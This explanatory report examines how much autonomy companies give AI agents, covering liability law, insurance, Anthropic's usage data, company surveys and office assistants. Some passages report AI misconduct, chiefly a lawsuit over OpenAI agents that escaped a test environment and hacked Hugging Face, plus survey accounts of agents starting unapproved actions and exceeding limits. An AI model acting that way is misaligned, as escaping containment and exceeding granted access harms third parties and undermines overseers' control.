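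In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline negligent after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada had refused to pay and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this argument and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

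The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only produced text. But a company's AI can repeat a mistake with every customer. If 5,000 passengers had relied on that answer and each had lost C$650, the airline would have owed C$3.25 million. An agent that can issue refunds might pay out the money before anyone at the company notices the error.

California has written a similar principle into statute. AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed someone. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, defendants can't use the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts says some AI developers had tried that argument. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists a labour federation among the bill's supporters, and the technology trade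 group TechNet and the state Chamber of Commerce as opponents.

Under AB 316, a company sued over its agent's actions can still argue that its own conduct didn't cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. Permission settings could be important evidence on this point. A company that gave an agent in bypass mode the password to its live database would find it hard to argue that a deletion was unforeseeable, while one that used a sandbox and narrow credentials could at least show that it had anticipated the danger.

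The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, puts more of the risk on manufacturers. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect even if the manufacturer wasn't negligent. If a defect is likely but the technology is so complex that the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect exists.

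Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it covers lost data only if they didn't use the data professionally. If a defective agent deletes an individual's family photographs, that person might recover money from its maker, but a company that loses its sales database to the same defect could not. The directive gives makers of agents a reason to choose cautious defaults for consumers. It affects other companies mainly when they build an agent into a product they sell.

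California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 over its handling of its own agents, which had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and of knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. Bonta calls the company a public nuisance, a legal term for a source of harm to the community. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones.

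California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has strengthened its safeguards since July. The suit is weeks old, so a trial is a long way off. If California wins, a judge could go beyond damages and dictate how OpenAI contains its agents.

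### From official advice to a default setting

On 1 May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* (CISA, 2026). Its central advice, as quoted in AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*, is that organisations should assume agents may behave unexpectedly and put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until security practices and tests mature. The guidance also calls for fail-safe defaults, which generally means a system stops when something goes wrong.

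These priorities don't require an approval prompt for every action. An agent that edits copies of files inside a sandbox is contained and its work is easy to reverse, so it could run all night without conflicting with the advice. The advice weighs much more heavily against an agent that can send payments or delete live data, because nobody can reliably undo those actions.

Most companies are free to ignore the guidance, but one reason to follow it is that a court may later ask whether they took reasonable care. US judges often use the Hand formula, under which a precaution is reasonable if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss, or B < P × L. The earlier cost comparison follows the same reasoning, so a court could find the company in it negligent for having no check, but would have little reason to find the individual negligent.

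Judges and companies usually don't know P or L precisely, so they rely partly on published frameworks. Trout and colleagues note that US courts already use NIST's cybersecurity framework to decide what counts as reasonable security, and expect courts to treat NIST's AI framework similarly. A security manager who follows official advice can cite it to a court, an auditor or a large customer, while one who departs from it to save programmers three hours a week has to defend that decision without that support.

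The advice reaches employees through software, and they may never have heard of CISA. A security office might, for example, turn "reversibility" into a rule that agents need approval to delete anything, and an administrator would then enter the rule in the managed settings. GitLab is testing a feature on its code-hosting platform that lets administrators set such rules. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes separate categories for tools that read, write and delete. Before an agent uses a tool, the software checks the administrators' rule for that category and for the user's role. GitLab may have built the feature for its own commercial reasons, so it is an example of how a company could apply the guidance, not evidence that the guidance influenced GitLab.

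### Does liability lower granted autonomy?

An insurance exclusion could change a company's decision about permission prompts. Suppose the company's staff catch 13.6% of harmful actions, the average for testers in Anthropic's study. Its agents still take 2.08 harmful actions a year, each causing a $200,000 loss. With insurance, the company pays the first $50,000 of each loss and the insurer pays the rest.

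| | Insured | Not insured |
|---|---|---|
| Company's share of each loss | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Yearly loss that manual approval prevents | $14,144 | $56,576 |
| Yearly cost of manual approval | $15,600 | $15,600 |
| Yearly loss that auto mode prevents | $92,560 | $370,240 |

If the only options were no review and manual approval, the insured company would turn the prompts off, and losing its cover would give it a reason to turn them back on. Insurers ask about controls because a customer who pays only a quarter of each loss has less reason to prevent it. But if auto mode catches 89%, as in Anthropic's test, it prevents far more than manual approval in both columns. Greater liability therefore gives a company a reason to use better review, which needn't mean asking a person more often. If a company keeps manual approval for legal protection, the approval may do little to reduce accidents.

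Claude Code sessions still start in Manual mode under its configuration for US health-privacy law. This suggests that legal obligations can keep a cautious default in place after other customers have moved to a different one. It isn't an example of new liability forcing a company to tighten a setting, because the law is much older than AI agents and employees can switch modes.

Legal pressure may have contributed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards, but the sequence of events doesn't show how much. The company made its first changes after the July break-in and before California sued, so the suit can't have caused them. However, the attorney general began investigating after the break-in, and OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to prevent another one.

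Some companies gave their agents more autonomy in 2026 even as they became more exposed to losses, which counts against a strong version of the claim. AB 316 and Verisk's exclusions both arrived in January. By the end of September, Gusto and Garner Health had adopted auto mode, and Anthropic had made it the default for Enterprise customers. Companies might have moved faster without the added exposure, but it didn't outweigh better automatic review and the burden of constant prompts.

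Trout and colleagues argue that insurance makes companies more willing to use agents. They point out that electric utilities refused to invest in nuclear power plants until insurance limited their possible losses, and that construction projects stalled after September 11, 2001, when insurers stopped covering terrorism. They also cite surveys in which about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed AI adoption over fears of errors, and over 90% wanted insurance designed for generative AI.

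Insurance costs more on average than the losses it covers, because premiums have to cover claims and the insurer's costs. It helps most with losses that a company couldn't survive. A firm worth $5 million might reasonably avoid an agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $20 million loss, even though the average loss is only $20,000 a year. If an insurer covers the risk for $30,000 a year, the firm can use the agent whenever its work is worth more than that.

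Trout and colleagues' historical cases make this plausible. Their estimate that about $200 billion of US economic output over a decade depends on insurers is much weaker, because the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company produced it by changing one input to an International Monetary Fund model without access to the full model. The ElevenLabs policy doesn't show that insurance was necessary either, because the company's platform already ran over three million voice agents when it announced the policy.

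Both views can be right about different companies. A company that can neither predict nor insure its liability has a reason to keep agents out of important systems. If the law is clear and an insurer charges less for a good sandbox, the same company can calculate what autonomy costs and may grant more of it. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) argues that companies should use human oversight where it reduces expected losses, not as a "default liability shield". The paper excludes open-ended exploration and self-improving loops from its pricing method because insurers have no comparable record of losses for them. For those uses, it recommends that insurers wait for narrower roles, explicit caps on losses or public rules.

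## How much autonomy agents are given: usage data and company surveys

Companies have legal and financial reasons to restrict their agents, but the evidence on how much they do so is patchy. Anthropic can observe some of this directly because it runs Claude Code and the public API, through which other organisations' software uses its models. In February 2026 it published a study of millions of interactions with the two. Evidence about companies specifically comes mostly from surveys, which have smaller samples and vaguer questions.

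### Turns, approvals and interruptions

Anthropic measured how long turns last in Claude Code. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

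Experienced users approved fewer actions one at a time. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

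The rise in auto-approval may reflect a change in the mix of users rather than growing trust. For example, employees on company accounts might use auto-approve in 10% of sessions and individuals in 50%, regardless of experience. If individuals account for a quarter of beginners' sessions and three quarters of experienced users' sessions, the overall rate rises from 20% to 40% without anyone using auto-approve more often. Anthropic's published figures don't separate company accounts from individual ones, so this explanation remains possible.

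Anthropic can't tell which requests on its public API belong to the same piece of work, so it had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 individual tool calls. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 2,000 actions a week, like the one in the earlier cost comparison, would take about 16 irreversible ones a week.

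These classifications can be wrong in both directions. Anthropic checked them by hand and found that Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the true share is probably below 73%. But Claude also couldn't detect people who review an agent's work later, in the customer's own software. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler.

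Claude also rated groups of similar API actions for autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10. Retrieving patients' medical records for someone who requested them scored 3.2, releasing bug fixes to live websites 4.8, and trading cryptocurrency for profit 7.7. Hospitals and businesses probably do more of the first two, while individuals can easily do the third. This fits with organisations giving agents less autonomy than individuals do, but Anthropic chose these groups as extreme examples, didn't identify who ran the agents, and couldn't confirm that the trades were real.

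### The argument for a deployment overhang

Anthropic bases its claim of a deployment overhang on these data and on METR's tests of capability. The argument has four premises:

1. Models can complete long tasks, according to METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5.
2. In practice, models work for much shorter periods. The median turn lasted 45 seconds, and even the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes when Anthropic made the comparison.
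3. Something besides capability determines how long they work. If capability alone did, the longest turns would have jumped whenever Anthropic released a new model, but they lengthened smoothly.
4. People can intervene less without getting worse results. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

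The five hours being compared with 45 seconds are human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR calculates this figure, called the model's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks, runs each model six times on every task, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long the task takes a human. The 50% time horizon is the human task time at which that chance falls to one half.

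According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At five times the speed, an agent would need one hour for a task that takes a person five hours. The longest turns in Claude Code lasted 42 minutes, so they may already have been close to what METR's estimate would suggest. The median turn is far shorter, but many requests are small.

Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Advancing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than advancing from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. So the ratio of 400 between five hours and 45 seconds doesn't mean that people use one four-hundredth of what the model can do.

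A 50% success rate is also too low for most unsupervised work. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 (time horizon about 2 hours 17 minutes) always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Users who can't tell in advance which tasks will fail have good reason to check the work, especially at companies with more to lose from failure.

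### Capability since February

The five-hour estimate is now about a year old, and newer models have longer time horizons. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model's limits. METR warned in May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

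METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

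Results from ordinary workplaces are also weaker than benchmark results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally with METR-style estimates for the same models, extrapolated from their scores on other tests. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as those observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. At OpenAI's ratio, a model with an extrapolated horizon of 33 hours would manage only one-hour tasks at work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

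The case for an overhang is therefore stronger than it was in February for well-specified programming tasks with automatic tests, but weaker for work that depends on context and judgment. A company that lets an agent repair code overnight but not choose a research direction may have judged the agent's abilities correctly.

### What made turns longer or shorter

The smooth growth of the longest turns is modest evidence that capability wasn't the only limit. But users don't all switch to a new model on the day of its release, and Anthropic was improving Claude Code throughout the period, so abrupt improvements in capability could still produce a fairly smooth curve. The longest turns also became shorter after mid-January, then lengthened again when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, as the AI engineering newsletter Latent Space pointed out. By Anthropic's reasoning, we shouldn't see a recovery coincide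 with a new model if trust is the main factor.

Better models could also explain the results among Anthropic's staff. The company released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 between August and December, and a more capable agent would succeed more often and need less help. The figures show that autonomy and success can rise together, but not that employees had been holding back an agent that was already good enough. The success figures also rely on Claude's own judgment of whether each task had succeeded.

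Agents often stop for reasons that have little to do with permission. Anthropic had Claude classify why Claude Code stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. It stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to request missing credentials or access in 12%, and to get approval or confirmation in 11%. Looser settings might have prevented some of the stops in the last two groups, 23% in total. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so some of the limit on its autonomy comes from how Anthropic trained it.

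The decline in January is the study's only hint about the difference between personal and company use. Anthropic suggests that people returning from the holidays may have switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work tasks. If so, the same people gave the same agent less autonomy at work than at home. Anthropic's other hypothesis, which could explain the decline by itself, is growth in Claude Code's user base, which doubled between January and mid-February. If that doubled the number of turns and none of the newcomers' turns were very long, the longest 0.1% of all turns would be the longest 0.2% of the earlier users' turns, so the 99.9th percentile would fall even if nobody had become more cautious.

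Later data show heavier use but don't establish who decides what agents may do. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and reports that users now average 20 hours a week with the tool. By June, a quarter of interactive sessions, some of them presumably at companies, started in bypass mode, according to Anthropic's figures on permission modes.

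### What companies say they allow

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), from Berkeley and elsewhere, surveyed and interviewed people who build companies' agents about how those agents work. *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (Business Standard, 2026) reports a survey by the IT services company Infosys and the advisory firm HfS Research. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of IT and security managers.

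| Reported by | Sample | Date | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 86 systems in use or on trial, selected from 306 survey responses, and 20 interviews | April–November 2025 | Gifts from Amazon, Google, IBM, SAP and others |
| Business Standard | 500 large companies | Published in 2026 | Infosys and HfS Research |
| Zorz | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Reported in October 2026 | Unclear; the expert comment comes from Illumio, a security vendor |

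Of the 60 systems for which Pan and colleagues had an answer, 68% ran fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% ran fewer than five. The earlier example of fixing a failing test took six tool calls, so nearly half of these systems might not have finished it without a person. The researchers recruited through their own professional networks, a Berkeley course and industry events, so the sample wasn't random. Even if it had been, with only 60 answers the true share behind the 68% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 79%.

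In 16 of the 20 cases described in the interviews, developers limited the agent's autonomy by laying out its sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It handles each task by itself but can't change the plan. Another investigates software failures and writes bug reports, but can't alter the live system. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent was confined to a sandbox where automated tests checked its work.

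In the survey, 38% of developers ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. This suggests that many companies limited their agents more because the agents made too many mistakes than because of liability or security policy. But tolerance for mistakes depends on their consequences, and Pan and colleagues mostly heard from engineers, whose ranking might differ from that of a company's lawyers. The systems in the interviews ran on models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which were much less capable than today's, so companies may have loosened some of the step limits since.

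Companies showed similar caution in the newer Infosys and HfS survey. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents were doing simple, rules-based tasks, and 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data, Business Standard reports. Infosys and HfS concluded that "containment, not capability, is the current ceiling". Companies' answers about comfort can't establish that, since a company might be uncomfortable because its agents are unreliable. Cost can also keep agents on simple tasks. The head of the engineering firm QBurst told Business Standard that most companies can't yet justify the most powerful models and should use cheaper ones.

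Among the systems Pan and colleagues surveyed, 69% retrieved confidential information, so the 12% figure doesn't mean that companies keep agents away from sensitive data altogether. Both results are consistent with least privilege, under which a hospital's agent may read one patient's file to complete an insurance form without having access to every file.

### The 70% that loosened approval

The companies in the survey Zorz describes seem much less careful, with 70% saying that AI now acts alone in cases that needed a person's approval a year earlier. The question measures change, so it reveals little about how much autonomy the companies grant. A company that had removed every check would answer yes, but so would one that used to require approval for every edit to a test file and now requires it only for live systems.

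In answer to another survey question, roughly three in ten organisations said they would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live system with nobody checking its work. Most wouldn't, which is consistent with the caution in the other surveys, but a substantial minority would accept more risk than Anthropic recommends for live systems.

Many companies also don't know exactly what their agents do. Although 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. About a quarter reported that an agent had started an action nobody had approved. Asked to name their two main controls for AI, only a quarter of respondents chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, making it the least common answer. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that companies intend to tighten an agent's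 permissions once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio has a commercial interest in saying this, but 62% of respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before putting the right safeguards in place.

These answers make company policy weaker evidence of company practice. A security office may believe its agents operate under strict limits while employees, or the agents themselves, exceed those limits. Surveys of managers would then make companies look more restrictive than they are.

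### How large is the gap between companies and individuals?

The available figures don't show that individuals are far more permissive than companies, even though 40% of experienced users' Claude Code sessions use full auto-approve and 68% of company systems stop within ten steps. Claude Code's figures include many employees, and the company systems were mostly products that developers had designed for other people to use. A limit on steps also differs from a permission prompt. An agent can take hundreds of steps in a day while asking before every edit, or stop after eight without ever asking for approval.

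Not all individual users give agents much autonomy. Even among the experienced Claude Code users, more than half of sessions may still have involved some manual approval, although Manual mode was the default at the time and some users may never have changed it. Some companies do give agents a lot of autonomy. Anthropic's staff reduced their interventions by almost 40% in four months, even though the company has a lot at stake.

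The evidence that many companies deliberately limit their agents is good, because findings from developers, managers and Anthropic's API data agree despite different methods and sponsors. The evidence that companies limit agents more than individuals do is much weaker, and none of it measures the size of the difference. The gap is probably widest in access to customer records, payments and live systems, where mistakes do companies the most harm and most individuals have nothing comparable at risk. The gap may now be small for approval prompts in coding tools, since auto mode became the default for companies as well as individuals in September.

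Anthropic could answer part of the question by publishing auto-approve rates for each subscription plan. It can presumably calculate them, since it changed the default one plan at a time. An employee who does company work on a personal Pro account would still be counted as an individual.

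## Office assistants and coding agents: how permitted tools shape opinions of AI

Many office workers never choose a permission mode, because the only AI tool their employer allows is an assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Excel and Outlook. In a 2026 blog post, Martin Alderson contrasts these people with power users who run coding agents such as Claude Code on their own computers, and notes that many of the power users aren't technical. He argues that company restrictions keep employees from seeing what AI can do, and that senior managers dismiss AI after trying only a weak version.

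### The 30-sheet spreadsheet

Alderson helped a non-technical executive convert a very complicated financial model, spread over 30 Excel sheets, into a Python program. Claude Code first worked out the spreadsheet's structure in plan mode, then wrote the program and added tests. The conversion took two or three prompts.

Once the model was in Python, the executive could ask the agent for analyses that are laborious in Excel, such as a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with randomly varied inputs. Suppose a spreadsheet forecasts a profit of $2 million from one guess at next year's sales and interest rates. If the agent runs the model 10,000 times with different guesses and 1,800 runs end in a loss, the company has about an 18% chance of losing money, a risk the single forecast didn't show.

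An employee at a large company might be unable to do any of this. According to Alderson, company computers often can't run even a basic script. A chat assistant could still write the Python program, but the employee couldn't run it to see whether it worked. The restriction also stops an agent from running code, reading the errors and fixing them, even if the underlying model is the same. Copilot had its own tool for running code, but Alderson found that it was slow and failed on fairly large files.

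This is one success, reported by an enthusiast who was there to help. Alderson doesn't mention comparing the program's results with the spreadsheet's, a check that matters because an agent that misreads a formula can write tests that repeat the mistake.

He also agrees that companies have good reason to worry about agents with uncontrolled access to live databases. He suggests giving employees an isolated virtual machine with network restrictions, where an agent can write code and read company data to produce reports. He doesn't think non-technical users can safely let agents create or edit company data yet.

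### What Copilot can do now

Microsoft has since fixed some of what Alderson complained about. By February 2026, it had released a feature that lets Copilot build and edit workbooks in several steps with models from OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Microsoft's *Agent Mode in Excel for desktop apps* (2025). Microsoft's *Powering frontier transformation with Copilot and agents* (2026) says that Copilot follows the permissions a company has already set on its files, and that users can review and reverse its changes.

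In June, Microsoft opened a more capable agent, Copilot Cowork, to all business customers, according to its announcement *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026). Telecom Live's *Microsoft makes Copilot Cowork generally available* reports that Cowork sends emails, builds Word and Excel files and schedules meetings, and asks users to approve sensitive actions first. In November, Microsoft combined Cowork and the ordinary chat assistant on one starting page. Spataro (2026) says in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* that employees can also choose between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, within the limits of company policy.

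Many employees still can't use the newest features. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 features in Microsoft's November announcements and found that only 76 were generally available, most of them for cloud customers and developers. The Copilot features that drew the most attention required an early-access program, an extra licence or both, so Office Watch advised readers to ask their IT departments. Alderson's description of Copilot is therefore out of date for the product itself, but it may still be accurate for employees whose companies haven't turned on the new features.

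### The argument that companies underestimate AI

Alderson's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People judge AI by the tools they use.
2. Companies allow more restricted tools than power users choose for themselves.
3. Senior decision-makers use the company's tools.
4. Senior decision-makers therefore underestimate AI.

If this is right, part of the deployment overhang may persist because the people who could loosen the restrictions don't know what an agent could do without them.

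Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead AI work at Tesla and also worked at OpenAI, supports the first premise. He wrote in April 2026 of "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability", according to Axios' *The three realities of AI*, and said that many people base their view of AI on a single session with the free version of ChatGPT. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that ChatGPT's voice mode fails very simple questions while OpenAI's best paid Codex model can spend an hour restructuring an entire codebase. Willison points out that voice mode used a much older and weaker model, which few users would guess. Someone who laughs at voice mode and someone who is amazed by Codex may both describe their own experience accurately, but they are wrong to assume that it applies to AI in general.

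Surveys also find that people who use AI more think better of it. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), most non-users had negative opinions of generative AI's capabilities, while casual and proficient users were overwhelmingly positive. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) found that nine people who had never programmed with AI rated it far lower than 48 users did, though nine is too few to support a general claim.

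Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, surveyed 242 developers and found a correlation of 0.58 between use of agents and trust in AI tools. Use therefore accounts statistically for about a third of the variation in trust (0.58² ≈ 0.34). Some of the correlation comes from how they measured trust, because one of their four questions asked whether people let AI do more of their work as they gain experience. None of these surveys shows that use causes the better opinions. The effect could also run the other way, since people who expect little from AI have less reason to use it.

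There is less evidence for the second premise. VentureBeat reports that in 2025 about one in four of OpenAI's enterprise customers hadn't enabled the connections that let ChatGPT read company data. Their employees had a more limited tool than they could have had, but most customers had enabled the connections.

The third premise is doubtful. In *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues studied 17 million messages from 1,764 organisations that use ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace version of ChatGPT. They found that executives who used it sent fewer messages than other users at the same firm. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that six months after a company adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, early-career employees sent 13 more messages a week than executives did.

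Executives' opinions may therefore come from staff reports, news coverage or vendors' demonstrations more than from the company's tools. Some executives may also be power users at home, like the one with the 30-sheet spreadsheet, but the records leave out personal accounts. These other sources can make people too optimistic. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) reports that decision-makers may choose AI tools because of mistaken beliefs and overconfidence in what the tools can do.

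### OpenAI's figures on heavy users

OpenAI ranks its enterprise customers each month by output tokens per active user. Output tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model generates. In June 2026, the top tenth of firms generated 8.3 times as many per active user as typical firms, which OpenAI defines as those between the 45th and 55th percentiles. The ratio was 2.6 in January, but the monthly rankings may include different companies in each group.

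OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* calls tokens "an imperfect measure of business value". A lawyer might get a 300-token answer that prevents a costly mistake, while an agent that keeps failing at a task might generate 300,000 tokens and produce nothing useful. The working paper by Chatterji and colleagues found no meaningful association between output tokens per employee and revenue per employee after accounting for other differences between firms. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question* that the revenue figures date from before employees began using ChatGPT, so they can't show whether it later made the companies more money.

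Token counts don't measure what an agent is allowed to do either. An agent confined to a sandbox can generate millions of tokens overnight, while one with full access to a company's systems might finish its work with a short script. The ratio of 8.3 could come mainly from differences in the share of users who have agents. Suppose a chat user generates 10,000 tokens a week and an agent user 500,000. A firm where 2% of users have an agent would average 19,800 tokens per user, and a firm where 30% do would average 157,000, about eight times as many. The first firm might have banned agents for most of its staff, or most of its staff might never have tried them.

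The figures on Plugins, which give an agent reusable instructions and can connect it to company data and tools, have the same problem. Each week, 21% of active users at the top firms used Plugins, compared with 9% at typical firms. OpenAI doesn't report how many users had permission to use them, so the share of permitted users who did is unknown. If a typical firm gave only 10% of its users permission, nearly all of those users used Plugins, but if it gave everyone permission, about nine in ten didn't use them.

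OpenAI doesn't blame tight restrictions for the gap. It says the top firms have the same models as other customers and set clear rules for what agents can access and when people must review their actions. In May, OpenAI's *Introducing B2B Signals* said that "access is no longer the differentiator". This doesn't refute Alderson, because two companies can have the same model while only one lets it run code or read the sales database.

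Chatterji and colleagues found that among US public companies that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, larger firms used it less per employee. This fits Alderson's claim that small companies get more from AI. But the researchers divided use by the whole workforce, so a company that bought accounts for a tenth of its staff would show low use per employee even if it placed no restrictions on those accounts. Most public companies are also larger than the small firms Alderson has in mind.

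### Other explanations

Habit can produce large differences in how much people use the same tools. According to OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI 2025 report* (2025), workers at the 95th percentile of use sent six times as many messages as the median employee. VentureBeat describes these as people at the same companies and adds that 19% of monthly users had never tried the data analysis feature, compared with 3% of daily users. Heise's *OpenAI publishes a vague report on the state of AI in companies* criticises OpenAI for not disclosing the size or origin of the companies it surveyed. Some of the difference must also come from people's jobs, since a programmer has more reason to send coding questions than a receptionist.

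Practice may also improve results. Axios' *America's next class war* reports that Anthropic studied over a million conversations and found a 10% higher success rate among people who had used Claude for at least six months. Differences in task, country and model didn't explain this, but more capable people may have signed up earlier. The effect is also small compared with the contrast Alderson describes. Permissions can affect habits too, because an employee whose assistant can't open the necessary files may stop trying to use it.

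Product quality explains part of Alderson's own example. If Copilot's code tool failed on large files because Microsoft gave it too little memory, an employer couldn't have fixed that by loosening its security policy. This year's improvements to Copilot should therefore raise employees' opinions of AI even at companies that haven't changed their policies, provided those employees get the new features.

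Cost may lead a company to restrict an agent it considers safe. Microsoft charges for Cowork by use, at $0.01 per credit, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork launches worldwide*. If a task used 200 credits and 10,000 employees each ran 20 tasks a month, the company would pay $400,000 a month. Petri's *Microsoft Releases Copilot Cowork to Automate Enterprise Workflows Across Microsoft 365* says companies can control this spending. An employee who reaches a spending limit may see only that the agent has stopped working.

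Old software can also make an agent look weak. Alderson points out that many large companies depend on systems with no API that an agent could use to request data or actions. Bypass mode wouldn't help an agent that can't connect to the accounting system. This obstacle may be shrinking, because agents can increasingly operate a browser or a computer's screen as a person would.

The kind of work people do also affects their opinions of AI, even when they have identical tools and permissions. Karpathy argues that AI has improved fastest at programming partly because automatic tests provide a clear training signal and partly because companies will pay a lot for the results. OpenAI says that other office work often gives an agent less context and no clear way to check the answer. A lawyer and a programmer with the same agent could therefore form different opinions of it, and both could be right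 about their own work. The 30-sheet spreadsheet is closer to programming than most office work is, because someone can check whether the new program gives the same numbers.

Agents are spreading quickly outside programming. Between February and June, the number of weekly Codex users at OpenAI's enterprise customers grew 108-fold in legal work and fivefold in engineering. OpenAI doesn't give the starting numbers, and growth from ten lawyers to 1,080, for example, would add far fewer users than growth from 10,000 engineers to 50,000.

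### How power users can overestimate AI

Power users often try agents on new, low-stakes projects, where agents have the fewest chances to cause trouble. Suppose someone builds a budgeting app over a weekend, and it handles 99% of transactions correctly. At 50 transactions a month, the owner would see about one error every two months and might consider the app excellent. A bank processing a million transactions a day at the same error rate would make 10,000 errors a day. The bank would also have to fit its software to old systems, audits and rules, none of which constrained the weekend project.

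Evidence from established projects is less favourable to AI. Mali and colleagues cite a 2025 randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. Today's agents are far more capable, so that figure is weak evidence of their effect now, but more recent results are also mixed. In a McKinsey survey from August 2026, cited by Ververs and colleagues, 25% of organisations at least doubled their productivity, while 30% became less productive. Yet 91% of the agent users in Ververs and colleagues' own survey said that AI made them more productive. These figures don't prove that the programmers were wrong, because the two surveys covered different people and a programmer can work faster while colleagues spend more time correcting the results. But the figures do suggest that a power user's impression is a poor guide to what a whole company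 would gain.

Karpathy may be subject to the same bias. He says he spends 16 hours a day directing agents, according to Axios, so he knows their abilities well, but few companies work as he does. Alderson's claim that a tiny team can outcompete a company a thousand times its size goes well beyond his evidence of conversations with small firms and a few examples.

### A test that would isolate permission

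The surveys above compare opinions with use, and OpenAI's records compare use between firms, but no published study seems to have compared the opinions of people whose employers allow them different tools. Alderson's argument is therefore plausible but untested.

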